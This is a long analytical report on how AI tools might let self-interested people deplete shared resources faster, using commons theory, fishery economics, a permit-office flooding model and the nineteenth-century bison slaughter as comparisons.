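# How AI Increases the Speed and Scale at Which Self-Interested People Can Damage Shared Resources, with Historical Comparisons

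## What a commons is, who harms it, and what AI might change

In June 2025 the board that regulates air pollution around Los Angeles voted 7–5 against a plan to charge fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. The board had received more than 20,000 emails opposing the plan through CiviClick, a company that sells AI-assisted software for advocacy campaigns. Reporters could not establish how the company had used AI, according to GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*. The board was also under other pressures.

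Millions of people share both the air over Southern California and the board's capacity to read what the public sends it. Each is a commons, something that many people depend on and no single user owns. People, firms and governments have damaged commons for centuries because they received the gains while most of the harm fell on others. The question is whether AI lets them do this faster, and to more people, even when their aims haven't changed.

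### Commons, common-pool resources and public goods

A common-pool resource is a commons that is hard to keep people from using, and where one person's use leaves less for others. A fishery is the usual example, because it is difficult to keep boats out of the open sea and each fish caught leaves fewer for everyone else. A public good, such as peace or a weather forecast, is just as hard to keep people from using, but one person's use doesn't leave less for others.

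The board's reading capacity is a common-pool resource, like the fishery. An agency that invites public comment cannot easily turn senders away, and the time its staff spend on one letter is unavailable for others. Air is harder to classify. It behaves like a public good when people breathe it, since one person's breath leaves plenty for the next. But it has a limited capacity to absorb exhaust, and a factory that uses some of that capacity leaves less for other factories. Antibiotics are also a common-pool resource, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio uses them as an example in *When Maximizing Individual Interests Can Make Us All Lose*. A doctor gains by prescribing them to be on the safe side and a farmer gains by giving them to cattle, but each use helps resistant bacteria spread, so the drugs work less well for everybody.

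Open access means that anyone may use a resource and no rule limits how much. The term describes the rules rather than the resource, so the same lake can be open access one year and under a quota the next.

### Hardin's pasture and Ostrom's villages

The best-known account of how self-interest ruins a commons is "The Tragedy of the Commons", a 1968 essay in *Science* by the American biologist Garrett Hardin. Hardin took the idea from William Forster Lloyd's 1833 lectures at Oxford and asked the reader to picture a pasture open to all. A herder who adds one animal keeps all the proceeds from its sale, which Hardin valued at nearly +1. All the herders share the harm from overgrazing, so the owner loses only a fraction of −1. It is therefore sensible for the herder to keep adding animals.

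Suppose an extra animal on a shared pasture earns its owner *b* and does damage *d*, which *n* herders share equally. The owner profits whenever *b* is larger than *d/n*, but the group loses whenever *d* is larger than *b*. With ten herders, if an animal earns 100 and does 300 of damage, its owner bears only 30 of the damage. The owner gains 70, while the group as a whole loses 200. The more people share the damage, the more destructive an act can be and still profit the person who does it.

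Hardin's essay was mainly about human population and argued for compulsory limits on births, an argument that people who later used the phrase "tragedy of the commons" have mostly dropped. For resources in general, Hardin saw two solutions, state regulation and private property. *Tragedy of the Commons after 50 Years* (Frischmann, Marciano and Ramello, 2019) objects that the allegory confuses a resource with the way people govern it, and open access with commons in general. In Hardin's story, the herders never talk to one another, so they have no way to agree on a limit.

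Real herders have often been able to limit their use of shared pasture. In *Governing the Commons*, the political scientist Elinor Ostrom (1990) described Törbel, a Swiss village of about 600 people whose residents founded an association in 1483 to regulate their shared pasture, forest and waste land. A 1517 rule forbade any citizen to send more cows to the summer pasture than he could feed over the winter. A local official fined those who exceeded their quota and kept half of each fine. The anthropologist Robert Netting, whose fieldwork Ostrom used, found the rule still in force more than four centuries later. In Japan, many villages hired mounted patrols to guard the common land. Rule-breakers could lose their harvest, tools and horses, and repeat offenders faced higher penalties. The institutions in Ostrom's chapter *Analyzing Long-enduring, Self-organized, and Self-governed CPRs* range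 in age from just over 100 years to more than 1,000.

Ostrom chose these cases because they had lasted, so they prove that users can govern a commons but don't show how often they succeed. Dietz, Ostrom and Stern (2003), in *The Struggle to Govern the Commons*, count hundreds of documented successes but also many failures, and find that no form of ownership, whether state, private or communal, works everywhere. In *Extension of The Tragedy of the Commons*, Hardin (1998) conceded that, judging by the critics, the original essay's most serious mistake was to leave out the word "unmanaged", but still thought ruin inevitable for an unmanaged commons. Ostrom agreed that people who decide alone and anonymously, for immediate gain, tend to take too much. They disagreed about whether users can get themselves out of that position, and the villages are strong evidence for Ostrom's view that they can.

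The long-lived institutions tended to share eight features, which Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, restates for the data, computers and models that go into AI. Three of them matter most here:

- **Boundaries:** everyone knows what the resource is and who may use it.
- **Monitoring:** the people who watch the resource and its users are users themselves, or answer to them.
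- **Graduated sanctions:** a first offence brings a small penalty, and repeated or serious offences bring larger ones.

The other five are rules that fit local conditions, a say for users in changing them, cheap ways to settle disputes, outside authorities that let users organise, and layers of organisation for large systems.

New technology can weaken these arrangements. Dietz and colleagues argue that a commons is easier to govern when technology changes at a moderate rate, monitoring is easy and users can readily keep outsiders out. They compare governance to a race, in which rules that suited earlier conditions become less effective as technology increases the damage people can do. Törbel's rule worked partly because cows are easy to count, and somebody counted the whole herd when it arrived on the mountain. A rule that each resident may write to a regulator once, in their own name, also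 requires a way to count residents. If software can write as a thousand of them, the boundary and the monitoring both fail, and a governed commons moves back towards open access even though its rules have not been repealed.

Rules can work even for a very large commons. Dietz and colleagues cite the Montreal Protocol of 1987, the treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Concentrations of the main chemicals had been rising faster than that of carbon dioxide, but the rise had slowed by the early 1990s, and concentrations then appeared to level off. Dietz and colleagues reported no such result for greenhouse gases.

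### Four things that AI might change

A large language model is an AI system trained on text that can write, summarise, converse and use software tools. An AI agent is an AI system, often built around such a model, that takes a series of actions towards a goal with little supervision. Both are for sale to anyone with an ordinary motive, including self-interested actors. A self-interested actor is a person, firm, faction or government that pursues its own gain and ignores the harm to others. Amplification is an increase in the effect such an actor can have without a change in its motives. AI could cause amplification in four ways.

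AI could reduce the money or effort each harmful act takes. In Hardin's example, the herder who adds an animal bears only a share of the damage, but most harmful acts also take money or effort to carry out. If *c* is the dollar value of that money and effort, the actor goes ahead whenever the benefit *b* is larger than *c* + *d/n*. Suppose a letter to a regulator is worth 50 cents to a campaign. If each letter takes five dollars' worth of somebody's time, the campaign sends none. If each letter costs one cent, the campaign sends as many as it can before the regulator stops paying attention, even though it is no greedier than before. Writing is only part of *c*, though, so a campaign that still has to find real residents and get their consent saves much less.

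AI could also increase scale, meaning the number of people, places or transactions one actor can affect at once. Greater scale can make a harmless act harmful. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a classification of large-scale risks from AI, gives the example of a chatbot that persuades one person to spend lunch in Central Park. That person has a pleasant walk, but if a million copies of the chatbot persuade a million people, the park becomes terribly crowded, even though nobody meant any harm.

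The third change is in speed, with less time passing between an actor's decision and the damage. Speed matters because defences take time. The air board near Los Angeles had worked on its fees for nearly two years before the vote, and few public bodies write rules much faster. The response lag is the time between the start of a harm and a rule or defence that limits it. If the harm runs at a steady rate, the damage done during the lag is that rate multiplied by the lag, so an actor who works ten times faster does ten times the damage even if the regulator is no slower.

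Last, AI could reduce the number of people whose help an actor needs. A company that wants to deceive its customers needs staff to do it, and so does a government that wants to watch its citizens. Those staff can refuse, ask for more money, or go to a newspaper. Replacing them with AI would do more than save wages, because some people would refuse the work at any wage.

Earlier technologies mostly made one or two of these changes at a time. Radio let a speaker reach far more people but still needed a large station staff, and automated trading cut delays to fractions of a second. The older cases are therefore useful for studying each change separately, but they are an imperfect guide to all four together.

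The people who protect a commons can also take advantage of each change. A regulator can use a language model to sort its mail, and Dietz and colleagues list cheaper monitoring among the conditions for good governance. So even if AI makes harm easier, the commons is worse off only if attackers gain more than defenders do, or gain it sooner. Theory alone is not enough to predict whether they will.

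### How AI safety writers put it

Critch and Russell think AI can harm society through the misuse of systems that work as intended, or through many systems interacting. They consider much of the early research on catastrophic AI risk too narrow because it concerned one advanced system that pursues goals its makers did not intend, a problem known as misalignment. The section *Collective Action Problems* in the AI Safety Book, a textbook, similarly argues that actors who each behave rationally can produce an outcome that none of them wants, even if each AI system is reliable.

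Critch and Russell sort the harms by asking who made the technology, whether the makers acted as one group, and what they expected or intended. Where no one group is accountable, they speak of diffusion of responsibility and compare it to a tragedy of the commons. Where one group is accountable, the effects may be bigger than it expected, or worse. Their remaining three categories involve makers who knew:

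- **Wilful indifference:** the makers want profit or influence and allow widespread harm as a side effect. Pollution, resource depletion and misinformation are among the examples.
- **Criminal weaponisation:** criminals create AI in order to do harm, for instance in terrorism.
- **State weaponisation:** states deploy AI in war, civil war or law enforcement.

A company that sells a product with wilful indifference to the harm it causes is acting like Hardin's herder. Critch and Russell add that an AI industry could resist regulation as oil and tobacco companies have, but potentially much more quickly. Their scheme sorts harms by the intentions of the people who create an AI system, but most of those who might use AI to overuse a commons only buy a subscription to a system someone else built. An indifferent lobbyist or a criminal can use a tool whose makers meant well, so the categories have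 to apply to users as well as makers. Critch and Russell illustrate the scheme mainly with invented stories, which show how a harm could happen but not how often it does.

This report concerns harm by people who use AI, which is separate from harm by an AI with aims of its own. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly separates malicious use by people from malfunctions of AI systems and from broad effects on society. Everything described in the previous section can happen with an AI that does exactly what its user asks. Obedience may even make the harm worse, because an assistant that never refuses can replace the willing helpers an actor lacks.

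It is not always clear whether a harm comes from self-interest. In one of Critch and Russell's stories, a company lets software automatically test new settings to win users. The tests favour settings that lead users to create problems for one another, which only the company's product can solve. Some employees object, and outside auditors cannot make sense of the system. Nobody at the company chose the tactic, but the company wanted growth before it used the software and kept the profits after people complained. The case belongs here because the motive is still self-interest.

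### Where the word stretches

The term "commons" fits a fishery exactly, as it does the hours that officials have for reading. Each is a stock that use depletes, and someone could in principle count what is left. Public trust fits less exactly because it has no such unit. One reader's trust in a newspaper doesn't use up trust that another reader needs, and a liar damages trust without taking any, which is closer to pollution than to fishing. Trust still resembles a commons in that individuals gain while the loss is shared, but nobody can calculate how much lying it can sustain.

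Considering the work that supports trust can close part of the gap. Garrido-Merchán reports an argument by Ostrom and Charlotte Hess that knowledge can count as a commons even though reading it does not use it up, because the labor needed to store, check and maintain it is limited. Similarly, checking a false story takes a measurable number of hours that fact-checkers cannot spend on the next one.

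Calling political freedom a commons stretches the word further. A government that silences its critics wants the loss it causes, whereas Hardin's herder does not want the grass to die. Unlike an ordinary user, the government also writes the rules. Ostrom's remedies depend on users who can meet, agree on limits and enforce them, which is what such a government tries to prevent. Frischmann and colleagues complain that "tragedy of the commons" has become little more than a catchphrase for any problem of free riding. Using the phrase that loosely for political freedom leads people to look for quotas and monitors when they need a court that can overrule the government, or officials who can say no to it.

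## Economic models of better technology in an unprotected commons

In Hardin's model, the pasture fills up in the same way whatever tools the herders own. Fishery economists needed a theory that accounted for technology, because boats kept getting better. They still use one from 1954, when the economist H. Scott Gordon combined a theory of profit with an equation for the growth of fish stocks that the biologist Milner Schaefer had applied to fishing. According to Squires (2009), in *Opportunities in Social Science Research*, Jens Warming had published the basic ideas in 1911, but in Danish, and they were neglected for decades.

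### The Gordon–Schaefer model

Let *X* be the weight of fish in the sea and *K* the most the sea can support. Without fishing, the stock grows each year by *rX*(1 − *X*/*K*), where *r* is the growth rate of a small, uncrowded stock. Growth is slow when few fish are breeding, and also near *K*, where food and space run short. It is fastest when *X* is *K*/2, where it equals *rK*/4. This is the maximum sustainable yield, the largest harvest the stock can replace year after year.

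The yearly harvest is *qEX*, where *q* is harvesting efficiency, *E* is fishing effort and *X* is the stock. For simplicity, effort can be the number of boats. Efficiency, which fishery scientists call catchability, is then the share of the stock that one boat takes in a year. Better nets, engines and sonar all raise *q*.

If fish sell at a price *p* and a boat costs *c* a year to run, the fleet's profit is (*pqX* − *c*)*E*. As explained in the FAO's *Bioeconomic Models*, a chapter from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, *c* includes what the crew and the money could have earned elsewhere. A boat with zero profit therefore still provides an ordinary living. Under open access, boats join the fishery whenever profit is above zero and leave when it is below. The fleet stops changing only when *pqX* = *c*, which means that

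*X* = *c*/(*pq*).

This formula contains neither *r* nor *K*, so the stock fishers leave in the water depends only on cost, price and technology. Biology does determine how much the fleet lands. If *q* doubles while *c* and *p* stay the same, the stock halves.

### What two doublings do

Suppose a bay can hold 100,000 tonnes of fish (*K* = 100, in thousands of tonnes) and *r* = 0.2. Fish sell for $1,000 a tonne and a boat costs $80,000 a year. At first a boat catches a thousandth of the stock each year, and then its efficiency doubles twice. The fishery settles as follows.

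| Harvesting efficiency *q* | Stock (thousand tonnes) | Yearly harvest (thousand tonnes) | Boats | Catch per boat (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 80 | 3.2 | 40 | 80 |
| 0.002 | 40 | 4.8 | 60 | 80 |
| 0.004 | 20 | 3.2 | 40 | 80 |

In the season after the first doubling, before the stock has fallen, each boat lands 160 tonnes and makes $80,000 in profit, which attracts new boats. They fish the stock down from 80 to 40, but the harvest settles at 4.8, up from 3.2. The second doubling also starts with a boom, but the harvest then returns to 3.2, because the remaining stock of 20 adds no more weight in a year than a crowded stock of 80. A third doubling would leave a stock of 10 and a harvest of 1.8.

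The top and bottom rows show the same number of boats, the same landings and the same catch per boat, but the bottom row has three-quarters fewer fish. A harbourmaster could not detect the loss from those records. Catch per boat stays at 80 tonnes because boats keep joining until the catch only just covers their costs. Fishery scientists often use catch per unit of effort as an index of how many fish there are, but FAO lists constant technology among the model's assumptions and notes that *q* often changes in practice.

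The harvest peaks at 5 when the stock is 50, the level of maximum sustainable yield. Better technology raises the long-run harvest when the stock is above that level and lowers it when the stock is below. In a richer version of the model, fishers differ in skill and the price falls as the catch rises. Buyers gain from cheaper fish, and the more skilled fishers earn more than they could elsewhere. Both gains grow with the long-run harvest, so better technology raises welfare only while the stock is above the level of maximum sustainable yield.

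That result concerns "regulated open access", in which rules limit gear or seasons but not the total catch. Many small fisheries work this way. Banning an efficient net makes people poorer if the stock is plentiful, but richer in the long run if the stock is overfished. So a technology that did no harm for years can start to do harm as the stock declines, even if the technology and its users stay the same.

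A single owner, or a community that limits its catch as a single owner would, would do much better and would gain a great deal from the technology. In the bay, the most profitable fleet is 20 boats both before and after the two doublings. Its profit rises from $200,000 a year to $3.2 million, and after the doublings it leaves a stock of 60. Under open access the profit is zero in both cases, because new boats enter until none is left.

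### Before the fishery settles

The table compares resting points, but a fishery can take decades to reach one. In an FAO simulation, catch and profits fell once the fleet had passed 630 vessels, more than the 578 the fishery could support in the long run. Boats then left and returned as profits changed, and the fishery took 50 years to settle.

The Gordon–Schaefer formula never gives an equilibrium stock of zero, because fishing becomes unprofitable before the last fish is caught. But FAO points out that the stock survives only if enough fish remain to sustain the population. Too many boats may also overshoot the equilibrium and wipe out a stock that would have survived there. Squires credits the economist Vernon Smith with an early account of how this can happen.

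If *q* keeps rising every year, *c*/(*pq*) keeps falling and the fishery never reaches equilibrium. Squires and Vestergaard (2018), in *Rethinking the commons problem*, add that one skipper's use of a technique doesn't stop others from using it, so an improvement on one boat can raise *q* across the fleet. They conclude that depletion can accelerate, and that the commons problem is worse than the standard analysis suggests. Software is even easier to copy than a fishing technique, so their argument should apply more strongly to AI tools.

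### When a rule arrives too late

In the previous section, damage during the response lag was the rate of harm multiplied by the lag, which holds if the resource doesn't grow back. If it does grow back, but more slowly than people harvest it, doubling the harvest rate cuts the time until it runs out by more than half.

In an invented example that resembles the hunting of the American bison, a herd of 7.5 million animals can add at most 750,000 a year. If hunters kill 1.5 million a year, the herd shrinks by at least 750,000 a year and is gone within 10 years. If better rifles or transport raise the kill to 3 million a year, the herd shrinks by at least 2.25 million a year and is gone within about 3.3 years. Doubling the kill cuts the maximum time to a third because births can replace up to half of the smaller kill but at most a quarter of the larger one.

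Suppose that a law to protect the herd takes five years to pass. It saves up to 3.75 million animals at the slower rate but none at the faster rate, because the herd is already gone. Legislators would have to act within 20 months to save half the herd at the faster rate. They would have no deadline if hunters took fewer animals than the herd replaced.

The example is more pessimistic than the Gordon–Schaefer model, in which hunters kill fewer animals as the herd shrinks. Killing the same number each year from a shrinking herd requires either hunting effort that keeps increasing or animals that stay in groups and remain easy to find. Where scarcity does slow the killing, legislators have more time to act than these calculations suggest.

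### Rules that have to keep strengthening

Scherrer and Galbraith (2020), in *Regulation strength and technology creep play key roles in global long-term projections*, simulated the world's fisheries from 1950 to 2100. They let *q* grow by 5% a year, the rate at which their model best matched past catches, and assumed severe climate change. Regulation began only after the catch in a place had dropped 25% below its historical peak, so some overfishing always came first. From then on, the change in fishing effort each year was

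*a*(*pqX* − *c*)*e*<sup>−*S*</sup> + *b*(*E*<sub>target</sub> − *E*)(1 − *e*<sup>−*S*</sup>).

The first part is the effect of profit on fishing effort, as in Gordon's model. The second is the effect of regulators, who move effort towards a target, here the level that gives the maximum sustainable yield. The constants *a* and *b* set how quickly fleets respond, and *S* is the strength of regulation. When *S* is 0, access is open. When *S* is 3, which Scherrer and Galbraith call weak regulation, profit keeps about 5% of its original weight. When *S* is 10, their strong case, it keeps about 0.005%.

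Under open access, the world catch fell by 60% between its peak in the early 2000s and the middle of the century. Under strong regulation, it levelled off at around 150 million tonnes a year. Weak regulation gave nearly the same catch as strong regulation until about 2050, but by 2100 the catch had fallen to around 50 million tonnes, and less than 3% of the original weight of fish remained. Profits stayed high for decades while the fish disappeared, much as in the harbourmaster's records.

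If *q* grows by 5% a year, it doubles every 14 years, and a boat's revenue rises with it as long as the stock and the price don't change. Even if regulation removes 95% of the weight of profit, the incentive to fish therefore returns to its original strength in about 60 years. Scherrer and Galbraith call this a "Red Queen race", in which regulation must keep getting stronger to have the same effect. Even with strong regulation, the stock started to shrink in the final decades. When they stopped the growth of *q* in 2020, weak and strong regulation gave similar results.

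The simulation gives an idea of how long rules of a fixed strength might hold, but it can't test whether real regulators face a race, because the race follows from the equation. *S* can't be measured directly in the real world, and real regulators also get better tools. Since the late 1980s, regulators in Alaska have kept the rate of fishing at about 30% of the rate that gives the maximum sustainable yield, mainly with strict quotas, while boats and fish-finding equipment improved. Matching that record in the simulation took an *S* of about 10.

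AI could raise efficiency by much more than 5% a year in some tasks. If a language model cuts the work of drafting a letter from an hour to a minute, that step immediately becomes 60 times as efficient. Fishing technology that improved by 5% a year would take 84 years to improve that much. But drafting is only part of the work in most harmful acts, so the overall gain would be smaller.

### Why technology can also make protection cheaper

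Riekhof and Noack (2024), in *Nature's decline and recovery*, argue that governments wait until a stock is in trouble before regulating fishing because regulation is expensive. They cite an estimate that its cost can reach a quarter of the value of the fish landed. Some costs, such as surveying the stock, are fixed. Monitoring costs depend on how many people have permission to fish, while enforcement costs depend on how many people without permission would like to. In their model, regulation is worthwhile only when its benefits exceed all these costs, so a period of overuse can be the best available choice.

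The technology that depletes the stock later helps to end the overuse. As productivity rises in the rest of the economy, fishers leave for better-paid work. Those who remain have better boats, so fishing pressure doesn't fall, but there are fewer fishers to monitor and fewer people who want to start fishing. This makes regulation practical, and the stock recovers. In data from many countries, fishing pressure tends to rise and then fall as countries get richer, while the number of fishers declines. This pattern fits the account but doesn't establish the cause, because rich countries differ from poor ones in other ways too.

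Higher wages also affect the stock under open access because they raise *c*, which includes what a fisher could earn elsewhere. If *c* grows as fast as *q*, the stock *c*/(*pq*) stops falling. In Riekhof and Noack's model, depletion continues only when productivity or prices grow faster in fishing than in other work. The stocks most at risk are those that grow slowly, have high fixed costs of regulation, or have users with no other good source of income.

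AI may not bring the same relief. Fishing fleets shrank as their technology improved, but cheap AI subscriptions increase the number of people who could flood an agency with letters or claims, and enforcement costs rise with that number. Better wages elsewhere also deter people only from harm that takes their time, and someone who leaves an AI agent to send claims overnight gives up no wages. But AI could also reduce the cost of monitoring each user, and in Riekhof and Noack's model regulation would then begin earlier.

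### From fish to paperwork

A similar model applies to an office that must check submissions, such as a permit office or a court. A person sends a submission when the expected benefit (the value of success multiplied by the chance of success) is greater than the cost of preparing it. The office can check a fixed number each month. If more arrive, the backlog grows by the difference.

Suppose the office can check 1,000 submissions a month, and preparing one takes $60 worth of time. Each month, 900 people expect a benefit above $60 from submitting, and another 600 expect between $10 and $60. Only the first group submits, so the office keeps up. An AI tool then cuts the cost to $10, and all 1,500 people submit. The backlog grows by 500 a month and reaches 6,000 after a year, which is six months' work. Many of the extra submissions may be honest ones from people for whom preparing one wasn't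 worth $60. This is an example of flooding, a surge in the number or complexity of submissions that strains the body processing them.

As in the fishery, an improvement can be harmless up to a point. An increase from 900 submissions to 1,000 would cause no backlog and would help the people who could now apply, but a further increase to 1,100 would create a backlog that grew every month.

A long wait can discourage people from applying, much as scarce fish discourage fishing. If a decision loses value with every month of delay, some people stop applying, and the queue stops growing once the wait deters 500 people a month. But the wait deters the people who most need a quick answer, whose cases may be good. A longer backlog gives those who want delay, such as a company that opposes a new rule, a reason to send more submissions.

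The office could also handle all 1,500 submissions by spending 40 minutes on each one instead of an hour. It would then miss more false claims, and their better chance of success would attract more of them. In this case, overuse can increase the reward for further use, whereas in the fishery it reduces that reward.

The comparison with fish has limits. People can copy text without using it up, so the scarce resource is the time to check it. An overfished stock has fewer adults to breed, so one bad year makes the next one worse. But an office gets a new month of staff hours however badly the last month went, unless the strain drives its staff away. Once the excess text stops arriving, only the backlog is left. People's trust in what they read may recover slowly, as a fish stock does.

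It is also easier to restrict access to an office than to an ocean. The office can charge a fee or require proof of identity, which restores some of the burden that AI removed, though a fee keeps out poor applicants as well as bulk senders. It can also buy its own AI tools. If they raised its capacity to 1,500 a month, the backlog in the example would stop growing. The model shows which quantities matter, but their values have to come from the records of real offices.

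### Many small incentives and one large harm

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers the same problem for civilisation as a whole. He hypothesises that at some level of technology, devastation becomes extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably prevent every crime, the world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, and people have a wide range of motives. Many care a good deal about money, power or comfort, and a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered badly for it.

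Bostrom's "Type-1" vulnerability involves a weapon so destructive and easy to use that any one of the few people who want mass destruction could cause it. Two other types require only self-interest. In "Type-2a", powerful actors can cause devastation and have an incentive to do it. *Civilizational vulnerabilities*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the leaders of powerful countries and influential companies as examples. In "Type-2b", a great many actors each have an incentive to do something slightly damaging, and the damage adds up to devastation. *The vulnerable world hypothesis by Bostrom* lists its nickname as "worse global warming".

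A Type-2b vulnerability is Hardin's pasture on the largest possible scale, with so many people sharing the damage that almost none of it falls on the person who causes it. AI could create such vulnerabilities by making a small harmful act so easy or inexpensive that people who had never bothered with it before find it worth doing.

Bostrom counts an outcome as devastation only if it kills 15% of the world's population or cuts world output by more than half for over a decade. Neither a permit office with a year's backlog nor a collapsed fishery comes close. He treats the hypothesis as an open question but thinks it would be unreasonable to dismiss it confidently. The typology is useful here mainly because it separates harms that require malice from harms that ordinary ambition can cause.

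Bostrom thinks that a general ability to stabilise a vulnerable world would require far more preventive policing and global governance. If governments can themselves be self-interested, this remedy creates a problem, because a state that could watch everyone to stop small harms could use the same surveillance to silence its critics.

### The Tragedy Index

Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, tries to measure how hard such problems are to solve. Dasdan identifies five conditions for a "structural tragedy":

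- Several actors make their own decisions.
- Each actor's selfish choice harms the others.
- The selfish choice pays better whatever the others do.
- All of them would be better off if all held back.
- Agreements to hold back are hard to enforce.

Dasdan rates each of the five conditions as low (10), medium (100), high (1,000) or extreme (10,000). The Tragedy Index is the geometric mean of the five values. AI governance scores 3,981, while climate change and nuclear security each score 1,000. Dasdan concludes that AI governance is harder than either by "orders of magnitude".

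The numbers don't support that conclusion, because 3,981 is only about four times 1,000, less than one order of magnitude. Most of that gap comes from the choice of scale, and Dasdan calls the choice of base 10 "somewhat arbitrary". If low counts as 1 and extreme as 4, AI governance gets 18 points out of 20, while climate change and nuclear security get 15 each. If each step up the scale doubled the value instead of multiplying it by ten, AI governance would score about one and a half times as much as each of the other two.

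The lead therefore rests on three steps of judgment that Dasdan made without measuring anything. The definitions also favour AI, which was bound to get the top rating on two of the five conditions because Dasdan uses it as the example of an "extreme" case. Bank runs score 1,000, the same as nuclear security, even though Dasdan notes that deposit insurance largely solved the problem for insured depositors. An index of how hard problems are to solve ought to give a lower score to one that governments have mostly solved.

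The index value of 3,981 also applies to future breakthroughs such as superintelligence. In a footnote, Dasdan rates today's competition in AI as high on four conditions and extreme on enforcement, and puts its index at roughly 1,000, the same as climate change. The formula gives about 1,585 for those ratings, but the gap reflects only one step on a four-step scale and means little.

The five conditions are more useful than the score because they can help identify what a remedy would have to change. Deposit insurance, for example, removed depositors' reason to rush to the bank. But the conditions leave out how much damage an actor can do in a year and how long it takes to introduce a rule, which determined what happened to the herd.

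## Hunting and fishing: what new technology did to shared stocks

The herd in that example was invented, but hunters on the Great Plains of North America destroyed real herds almost as quickly. According to *Buffalo Hunt* (Taylor 2011), 10 to 15 million bison were alive in about 1865, and fewer than 100 wild ones were left on the plains by the late 1880s. Most of the killing on the plains took little more than ten years, whereas settlers had taken more than a century to clear the bison from the land east of the Mississippi.

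Taylor, an economist, attributes that speed to three conditions and argues that the slaughter required all of them:

- In about 1871, tanners in Europe found a cheap way to turn bison hides into leather.
- The price of hides hardly changed, however many the hunters sold.
- No rule limited the kill.

### A market for summer hides

Native people had long tanned bison skins into robes, but the work was slow and used the animal's brain, liver and fat. Only thick winter coats made good robes, and in winter bison scattered into small groups in sheltered valleys. They gathered in enormous herds in summer, when their coats were worthless. *Buffalo Hunt* (Taylor, 2007), an earlier version of the paper, noted that this seasonal pattern had protected the bison, because they were valuable only when they were hard to kill. Hunters could sell the meat, but it often spoiled before it reached a buyer.

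The new tanning method ended that protection because tanners could make leather from hides taken in any season. The leather went into machine belts and boot soles. In August 1872, *The Times* of London reported that New York tanners had failed to soften the hides, but that English buyers had taken several bales and ordered 10,000 more. It predicted that hunters would wipe out the herds within a few years.

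Taylor's figures show why so many people took up hunting. A good shot could kill 60 bison a day, and a crew of four working 25 days a month could sell the hides for about $4,500 at $3 each. In other work, the four could earn about $200 a month between them. The difference had to cover ammunition and wagons but still left a large profit.

The method raised the price *p* without making bison easier to kill. A better rifle would have raised the harvesting efficiency *q*, and under open access either change lowers the stock that hunters leave alive. Taylor doubts that rifles were decisive, because powerful breech-loading models were available years before the slaughter. The Sharps "Big 50", perhaps the most popular buffalo gun, came out only in 1874, three years after the slaughter began. Someone watching only for new hunting gear would have missed the invention that mattered most. AI could likewise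 harm a commons by making something worth taking, as well as by making it easier to take.

Bison leather competed with cattle leather in a huge world market, so the surge in bison hides did not lower the price enough to send hunters back to other jobs, as it normally would have. Even in 1875, the peak year, bison made up only 3–4% of the world's hide exports. The export price fell only from $3.93 a hide in 1871 to $3.28 in 1885. It also did not rise as the herds shrank, so there was no price incentive to save the remaining animals.

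The 2007 version also models a country that sells all its hides at home. The herd still shrinks after the invention, but the price of hides rises as bison become scarce. The model produces a rush of hunters followed by an exit only if buyers can easily switch to other leather. Otherwise, the number of hunters stays steady or keeps growing while the herd declines. So steady world prices help explain why the slaughter was so sudden, but an unprotected herd could have shrunk without them.

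### Counting hides from trade records

Nobody kept a full count of the kill. In the 1870s Colonel Richard Dodge asked three railways how many hides they had carried, got figures from one, and multiplied them by three. Taylor instead worked from US trade statistics, which put cattle and bison hides in the same category. The calculation had four steps:

1. Divide the value of each year's hide exports by the price of a hide. The number of hides rises from under 100,000 in 1867 to just over 1.2 million in 1875.
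2. Estimate how many cattle Americans slaughtered each year, using an economic model of the cattle industry.
3. Assume that every hide exported in 1870, before the bison trade, and in 1886, after it, came from cattle. On that assumption, exporters shipped 1% of cattle hides in 1870 and 1.7% in 1886. For the years between, assume that the share rose in a straight line.
4. Subtract the cattle hides from the total and count the rest as bison.

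The result is almost 6 million bison hides, about 5 million from the southern herd and 1 million from the northern one. Adding an allowance for hides that rotted or that hunters ruined brings the estimated kill to almost 9 million. For 1872–1874, Taylor's method gives 1.7 million hides and Dodge's gives about 1.4 million.

The straight line is the weakest step, because any temporary surge in exports of cattle hides would be counted as bison hides. Taylor therefore made a second estimate from the import records of Britain, France and Canada. British and French tanners could use bison hides, but there is no sign that Canadian tanners could. The United States normally supplied about 0.5% of the raw hides imported by Britain and France, but its share rose by nearly 5 percentage points while hunters were destroying the southern herd. If Europeans had simply wanted more leather, they would have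 bought more from every country, and the American share would have stayed the same.

Canada is a poor comparison, however, because it already bought more than 90% of its raw hides from the United States, so that share had little room to rise. The increase during the northern hunt was only about 1 percentage point, too small to rule out chance. The trade records are therefore good evidence of large exports from the southern herd but much weaker evidence about the northern one. Taylor calls the overall case "largely circumstantial".

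### Railways, soldiers and Native hunters

Railways helped the trade in bison hides, since one line carried almost 460,000 of them between 1872 and 1874. Many histories blame the railways for the slaughter. Taylor argues against this because the Union Pacific had crossed bison country by 1867, four or five years before the slaughter, and because railways brought only 22.8% of the hides that reached New York between 1876 and 1879. The date is a better argument than the percentage, because the percentage covers hides of every kind, including those that arrived by ship from other countries.

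Taylor finds much better evidence that the US government chose not to protect the bison than for another common explanation, that the Army exterminated them to force Native people onto reservations. Nobody has found an order to exterminate the bison, and the accounts of wasteful killing by soldiers involve tens or hundreds of animals at a time. In 1874 Congress passed a bill that would have let only Native hunters kill female bison on federal land, but President Ulysses Grant never signed it. His interior secretary had written the year before that he would not "seriously regret" the loss of the bison, because it would make Native people depend on farming. Yet the same government limited the seal hunt on Alaska's Pribilof Islands to 100,000 animals a year, and it could have taxed bison hides at the ports. The 2011 version of Taylor's paper attributes the slaughter to American policy as well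 as to Europe, while the 2007 version traced it to Europe alone.

The army also helped to create the open access that Taylor's explanation requires, because hide hunters moved in once it had defeated the Native nations defending their territory. Until the army defeated them in 1875, the Comanche fought hide hunters on land they had been granted in an 1867 treaty. In the north, hide hunting was extremely dangerous until the army had defeated the Sioux, and it boomed in 1881.

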